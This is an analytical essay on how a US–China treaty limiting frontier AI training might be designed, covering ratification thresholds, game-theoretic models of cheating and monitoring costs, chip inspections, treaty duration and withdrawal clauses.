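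A related text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has similar closing articles but a larger council, whose 15 members would decide most matters by majority, so neither rival could block an inspection alone. Parties would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to move all large groups of AI chips into declared facilities. If the treaty took effect for the United States first, Washington would have to declare its data centres while China's remained secret. A rule that the treaty takes effect only after both have ratified it would prevent that.

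The Council of Europe's AI convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit frontier development. It takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the organisation's member states (Council of Europe, 2024). Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a treaty database entry, listed 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026 but only one ratification, by the European Union in May. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so the convention needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members.

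No state can block that convention. Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay could bring it into force by ratifying it, but two years after it opened for signature, no state had done so. A low threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that a treaty will enter into force quickly.

If the convention took effect this way, it would bind neither of the main rivals. The United States has signed but not ratified, and China has not signed. Because China did not help draft the convention, it could join only after entry into force and by invitation, which any party could veto. Amendments also need every party's acceptance, so a state that could not stop the convention from taking effect could, as a party, block later changes to it.

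### How much of the frontier must a treaty cover?

In a simple model posted online in 2026, the value of membership to a single AI developer grows with coverage. Coverage is the share of frontier capacity that is inside the system and that inspectors can credibly verify. At full coverage, membership is worth 0.8 to the developer. Following the rules reduces its payoff by 0.2, and it runs a 6 per cent risk of an undeserved fine of 1.46. The developer therefore benefits from joining only if coverage is above a threshold of (0.2 + 0.06 × 1.46) ÷ 0.8, or about 36 per cent.

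A heavier fine deters cheating but makes honest developers more reluctant to join, because inspectors sometimes make mistakes and could fine them unfairly. Tripling the fine would raise the required coverage to about 58 per cent, while halving the risk of an undeserved fine would lower it to about 30 per cent. Better inspections may therefore make a treaty easier to start as well as easier to enforce.

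The numbers are invented, and two of the model's assumptions fit rival states badly. The model assumes that staying out is always worth zero, which rules out free-riding because an outsider gains nothing from the members' restraint. It also assumes that each additional share of coverage adds the same value, whereas an American company would care much more about bringing in a Chinese competitor than about adding the same capacity in France. The 36 per cent figure is therefore no guide to where a treaty should set its threshold. Counting verified capacity instead of signatures is still a good idea, since a government can sign and hide its data centres.

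### When both rivals must ratify

A treaty limiting training could be written to bind neither the United States nor China until both have ratified. Between equal rivals, such a clause could help even when each would race if it were sure the other would pause, a situation that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Both would still prefer a joint pause to a joint race, because their chances of winning are equal either way and only the race risks catastrophe. The clause removes the option of staying out while the other pauses, though each would still be tempted to ratify and then cheat.

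A minimum-participation clause doesn't help if one state would rather race than have the treaty, as the leader would in Aarne and Petrie's main example. That state would refuse to ratify unless it got better terms or a side payment.

Even if both states want the treaty, one may gain by delaying it. Suppose the treaty would freeze their capabilities at current levels, which is worth 1.2 to the leader and 0.8 to the laggard. The laggard expects to catch up within a year, after which the treaty would be worth 1 to each. If another year of racing carries a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0, waiting is worth 0.9 to the laggard, so it delays. It would ratify now only if it thought the risk was above 20 per cent.

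If the leader instead expects its lead to grow, it may be the one that delays. Suppose the treaty would be worth 1.3 to it in a year. The leader would then wait only if it put the risk below about 8 per cent. It is less willing to wait in this example because it has more to lose and less to gain.

It isn't obvious which of these cases applies to Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Washington may expect its chip controls to widen that gap, while Beijing may expect its growing chip industry to narrow it, which would give both a reason to delay.

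Domestic politics could cause delay too. An American treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, and the test ban got less than half. China's leaders face no comparable obstacle. The clause would protect China from being the only state bound while the Senate debated, but an American president could also point to reluctant senators and ask for better terms.

States may also use the delay to race harder. The *Tentative Draft* would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, but it sets a separate limit on further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. A government that expected the treaty to start in six months would have good reason to finish its largest models first. The two states could discourage this by choosing a cut-off date before they announced the treaty.

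The two rivals could also apply the limits provisionally from the day they signed, until both had ratified or a deadline passed. States have done this for much longer, applying the GATT provisionally from 1948 until the WTO took over in 1995. But provisional limits would require inspections from the start, and a state could use the pause to prepare for a faster race afterwards.

This threshold doesn't need to include third states. Scher and colleagues expected that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably take a couple of years to reach their level. That estimate may be too long now that AI is improving faster, but it suggests the two could start alone and then use chips, market access and payments to bring in the others. Waiting for third states to ratify would give them bargaining power over an agreement that could begin without them.

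A participation threshold usually determines only when a treaty takes effect. Under general treaty law, a treaty doesn't end merely because its membership later falls below that threshold. If a clause required both rivals to join before the treaty took effect, and one later left, the other would therefore not be released automatically unless the treaty separately provided for that.

### Light duties first

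A treaty could impose light duties at once and apply the participation threshold only to heavy ones. Each state might begin reporting incidents and protecting its model weights as soon as it ratified. The limit on training would take effect only when both the United States and China had ratified and inspectors had confirmed what chips each had.

Scher and colleagues propose to build up to their full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The *Tentative Draft* advises against taking smaller steps first, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer until it is too late. This is a serious objection to negotiating a series of separate treaties, but it has less force against a single treaty that already contains the heavy duties and the conditions for starting them.

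The early stage could also supply information that the later one needs. States can't use a share of compute as a threshold until they know how much compute each has, and a register of chips would provide a first estimate. If one state's declarations disagreed with satellite images or sales records, its rival would find out before giving up anything important. But both sides would have to exchange their registers at the same time, since a list of data centres would be useful to a spy or a military planner.

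The greater danger is that governments would stop after the first stage. Incident reporting and better security are useful to both countries, and their leaders could present these as a success without accepting a limit on training. The treaty could provide for the light duties to end if the second stage hadn't started by a certain date, but governments would then be threatening, like the nine states, to give up something that still benefits them. It would be more convincing to hold back something each side wants. Washington could delay wider chip sales, and Beijing could delay long-term supplies of rare earths, until the limit on training took effect.

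## How do verification, duration and exit rules affect the decision to sign?

Even if a treaty binds neither the United States nor China until both have ratified it, each still worries that the other might cheat afterwards, or that the treaty might turn out badly and be hard to leave. Payments and trade threats make joining more attractive but do little about either worry, so a government might refuse even a treaty whose terms it likes.

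### The price of deterring a secret advance

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. At the start, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader, and the rest comes from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months rather than six.

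During the pause, both states stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes development at the start, the leader has 12 months to find out and restart before the follower catches up. This response window shrinks as the pause goes on because compute doubles every six months in the model, so a secret effort that starts later goes faster.

In Gan's example, the pause is worth 2.5 to each state before it pays for monitoring, and a race is worth 1. A state that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time, and 1 if the rival does, because the race resumes. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 per cent, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

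A shorter window requires faster detection, which costs more. Each state gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so the pause can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each state no more than 1.5.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring, per state | Gain left after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
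| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The cost reaches 1.5 when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. From then on, both states would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, even though the gap between their models hasn't changed.

The pause can last longer if the treaty also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research. In the example, this lowers the risk of catastrophe during the pause from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which makes cooperation more valuable and extends it to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a state that cheats to catch up before the leader restarts, and the model no longer applies. Doubling that cost rules out cooperation from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart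 after discovering a breach, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9.

All these dates depend on an illustrative calibration. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from judgments by the AI Futures Project, and chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as examples. The dates change a great deal under other assumptions. If the model uses the 80 per cent risk of catastrophe that a race carries in the scenario behind the calibration, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would be too afraid of a race to restart in response to a breach, so it couldn't deter breaches. The shrinking window is more robust than any of the dates, since it appears in every variant Gan tried.

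In this model, monitoring can also deter cheating without reliably preventing it. At a 32 per cent chance of discovery, a state that cheats anyway succeeds about two times in three. Even if each state spent the full 1.5 on monitoring at the start of the pause, the chance of timely discovery would be only about 49 per cent, so a government that insisted on near-certain discovery would not sign.

The window is shorter still if the rivals have similar amounts of compute. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. A pause between them could not begin at the original monitoring cost, but it could at half that cost. Giving China advanced chips as a reward for joining, as some have proposed, would therefore leave Washington less time to respond to a breach. Limiting chip production during the pause would leave it more time, and the window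 would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could start by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that they could do this immediately if governments let them in. Satellite images, electricity use and ordinary spying would help find undeclared sites.

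Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. Harack finds that states can't yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. In one scheme, devices on a data centre's network would record a short code for each piece of data that passed through. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it can later be used to prove that nobody has altered them. The two states would also build a neutral data centre together. Its computers would check the original data against the codes, run the agreed tests and report only whether the activity was allowed.

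New security features built into AI chips would take years to reach enough data centres, and a rival would struggle to confirm that they had no hidden purpose. Devices in the network are simpler and might take only months to develop. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes a pilot it is building on a single rack of Nvidia chips. The pilot falls far short of a system that could monitor a large data centre when a government is determined to evade it.

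Harack expects verification of AI weapons to remain limited even after five years of work, because armed forces won't let a rival examine their weapons closely. Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but this is one of the hardest things to check.

"AI 2040: Plan A", the AI Futures Project's scenario, relies heavily on inspections. In it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, as Gan summarises it, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, the two countries would track 98.5 per cent of chips. The necessary technology would take one to two years to develop,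 and the plan assumes it would be about ten years before anyone could build large amounts of compute that inspectors couldn't track.

The missing 1.5 per cent could still matter. For a country with the equivalent of ten million H100 chips, it would be 150,000 chips. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, those chips could reach their treaty's limit for one training run in about two hours. That would be a serious breach of their treaty but a much smaller threat under Plan A, which would already have allowed far larger runs before the pause.

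Ordinary computers are a less likely way around the inspections. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run across scattered machines reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Better algorithms are a bigger danger to the plan. One participant in the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that if a very efficient method appeared, both governments could run it in secret. The deal would then last only if both feared the technology enough to leave it alone.

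### When openness is itself a risk

Inspections can make a state less secure, because the information that shows it is complying may also help its rival to attack or overtake it. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is partly why arms control is rare, as Gan notes. If the rival needs to see more than the state can safely reveal, they can't agree on inspections even if both want the limits.

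Rivals could use a list of a state's AI data centres to choose targets for sabotage. An inspector who reads training code to check that a run is legal may learn a technique that the inspector's own country lacks. The neutral data centre is meant to prevent such leaks, but it can't hide where the chips are. Harack suggests that governments avoid putting AI facilities next to sensitive military equipment, so that they can admit inspectors later.

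Gan's model counts only the money and other resources that monitoring takes, so it leaves out this danger. In the table, each state is only 0.30 better off twelve months into the pause than if it were racing. Either would prefer to race if it thought inspections had weakened its security by more than that.

Third states usually have less to hide, because a country with no frontier developer reveals few AI secrets by letting inspectors count chips in a commercial data centre. It is more likely to object to the inconvenience and expense, which a treaty fund could cover.

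### Would China simply cheat?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to take the benefits of a treaty and ignore its obligations. They argue that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies didn't have to. China is also behind in models and chips, so it would gain by slowing the leader down. They cite Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet breaches of nuclear agreements, and recommend that the United States deny China the technology instead.

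Dodge and Hochberg are right that a treaty shouldn't depend on each country's courts to enforce it. A company in the United States would find it harder than one in a rival state to hide a breach from journalists, employees and judges, so a treaty without inspections would probably bind Americans more tightly. But this is a reason to insist on inspections, which Dodge and Hochberg believe can't work. The same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign, and they say that neither computing time nor model weights are suited to inspection.

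That objection is strong against rules on how people use a model but weaker against a limit on training, because training takes large numbers of chips in places that inspectors can visit. Their alternative also requires Washington to know where advanced chips go, and they complain that smugglers and cloud customers already get around export controls. Washington could learn more from an agreement that let inspectors into Chinese data centres than from export controls alone.

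Wagman (2026), who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact doesn't need trust. It only has to make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater for compliance to be the rational choice. Gan quantifies the same idea with the 32 per cent figure. Neither state in the model trusts the other, and each complies because cheating isn't worth the risk.

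Wagman proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research. This would be a smaller commitment than a permanent limit, but some of the signs would be much harder to verify than a chip count. A government reluctant to slow down could also dispute whether a sign had appeared.

Inspections make a pause possible without requiring trust, but states may still race. In Gan's model, a race remains a stable outcome even when a pause is possible, because a state that expects the other to cheat will cheat too. For a pause to happen, each government has to expect the other to choose it.

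### How long should the treaty last?

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes a five-year limit on training compute. During that time, a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing the limit, covering out-of-control AI, misuse and social upheaval. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty for two more years or let it end. The idea comes partly from the Vienna Convention of 1985, under which states agreed to study the ozone layer before they accepted any cuts. Finke would instead impose the limit first and leave only the conditions for relaxing it until later.

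Such conditions are hard to write. A treaty could relax its limit after a period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. A good record with restricted models would also be weak evidence that more powerful ones are safe. A panel of experts might judge the danger better, but governments would be reluctant to let it decide for them.

A fixed end date is simpler and makes it easier for a cautious government to sign, but developers who expect the treaty to lapse will spend its last months preparing to race. Five years is also about three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example.

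Gan suggests tightening the standard for detection as the pause goes on, or restarting sooner. Suppose the parties agree at the start that inspectors must find any breach within a year. If the follower starts cheating 12 months into the pause and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower had already caught up with the leader 8.6 months after it started cheating. The parties would therefore need to review regularly how quickly inspectors can detect a breach. The Montreal Protocol's parties adjusted limits on chemicals in a similar way, but parties to an AI treaty might have to adjust inspections every few months.

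The length of a treaty can also affect who joins. In Battaglini and Harstad's climate model, the threat of a short treaty gives a country that might stay out a reason to join. Harstad adds that a long treaty has a drawback, because nobody knows what the limits should be decades ahead.

This argument favours short terms for AI, since governments can hardly tell what limit will make sense in two years. The effect on participation probably wouldn't extend to the main rivals, because if China or the United States stays out, the other is unlikely to accept even a short pause. The threat of a brief pause might persuade an important third state, such as a chip supplier, to join if that state wanted a lasting pause and the two rivals would agree only to a brief one without it. But the rivals would be taking a considerable risk to recruit one more member, since an expiring pause could lead them to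 stockpile chips.

### The right to leave

Finke surveyed eight treaties or sets of treaties on weapons and the environment. None lists the conditions under which it has achieved its purpose and should end. Most deal mainly with what happens when one state wants to leave.

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice of withdrawal | Must the state give a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years, then until a party gives notice | 2 years | No |
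| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | Yes, extraordinary events |
| START, on nuclear arms (1991) | 15 years, extendable by 5 | 6 months | Yes, extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | 1 year, and none in the first 3 years | No |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months | Yes, extraordinary events |

Having to cite extraordinary events is a weak restraint on leaving a treaty. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to announce its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, although many states don't accept that it has left.

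Finke proposes letting a state leave an AI treaty on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The notice period is based on a scenario in which an outsider suddenly acquires enough chips to rival the members. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members that gave notice when the outsider started building would be free of the treaty by the time it finished. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

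Four months is a fairly short notice period for withdrawal. Finke calculates that it falls at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) examined in *Exit, No Exit*. Koremenos and Nau also found that agreements tend to require longer notice when members are tempted to break their promises, as they would be under a pause in AI. Finke worries more about outsiders than about other members, and so arrives at a shorter period.

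Evidence from environmental treaties doesn't show that easy exit attracts signatures. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) examines 619 of these treaties. Between 2004 and 2014, states were much more likely to sign treaties that required over 12 months' notice to withdraw than those that required exactly 12. But between 1994 and 2004 they were less likely to, and only about 2 per cent of the treaties required such long notice. States were also more likely to sign if they had accepted a similar clause before, which suggests that officials often pay the clause little attention. They would surely study it more closely in a frontier AI treaty.

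### What the Paris withdrawals cost

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The agreement's three-year bar on giving notice and its one-year notice period delayed the exit until 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election. President Biden took office in January 2021, and the United States rejoined after 107 days outside the agreement. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the three-year bar had long expired, so the exit took only a year.

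Galbraith (2018) observed that a president can legally take the United States out of most major agreements, but presidents had rarely done so. That political restraint looks weaker now. Dodge and Hochberg doubt China's promises, and China also has reason to doubt that an American promise would survive the next election. China might demand more in return for signing, or avoid any concession it couldn't reverse.

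Leaving a treaty damages a state's relations with the remaining members. Between 1945 and 2010, states ratified multilateral treaties 74,255 times and withdrew unilaterally only 572 times. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, studied the first withdrawal from each of 222 treaties. Over the next seven years, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the state that had left. States outside the treaty showed no similar reaction. The damage was greater when the withdrawal was prominent or harmed others, and after exits from security or economic treaties it also spread to agreements on other subjects. The prospect of such damage might matter to a third state that depended on the members' goodwill, but it would hardly restrain a leading power that expected to win the AI race.

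### Easy exit or costly exit?

Easy exit makes signing more attractive because it limits a government's losses if signing proves to be a mistake. Suppose a government sees a 70 per cent chance of gaining 1 from a treaty and a 30 per cent chance of losing 3. If it could never leave, it would expect to lose 0.2 and would refuse to sign. If it could leave after losing only 1, it would expect to gain 0.4 and would sign.

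However, its rival would have the same right to leave. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the rival will leave suddenly, and the government would lose 2 if it did, the government's expected gain of 0.4 becomes an expected loss of 0.2. If a notice requirement reduced the loss from the rival's exit to 1, the government would expect to gain 0.1 and would sign. The true gain would be a little smaller, because notice would also delay the government's own exit. Both governments therefore benefit from being able to leave, provided neither can gain much by leaving suddenly.

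Attaching severe consequences to exit creates its own dangers. Finke points out that a state is more likely to break a treaty if it has no acceptable way out. Secret cheating is worse for the other side than open withdrawal, which at least starts a notice period that both sides know about. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that letting each country destroy the other's new data centres, as Plan A proposes, could tempt a government to strike first in a crisis or after a false alarm.

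For the two rivals, a moderate notice period seems better than a very short or very long one. The limits and inspections should continue until the period ends, and both states should then be released at the same time. If one state left openly, the other would lose little time, because it could restart when the first did. But the departing state might have prepared while the treaty was in force, for example by building up a larger stock of chips, so inspectors would need to keep counting chips until the last day.

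Most third states could be allowed to withdraw more easily, since their departure wouldn't change who leads in AI. The exceptions are chip suppliers and countries that receive chipmaking equipment in exchange for joining. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a draft treaty with commentary, warns that a country could join, build up a supply chain for AI chips and then withdraw. A longer notice period would give other members time to react, but the country would still keep its factories.
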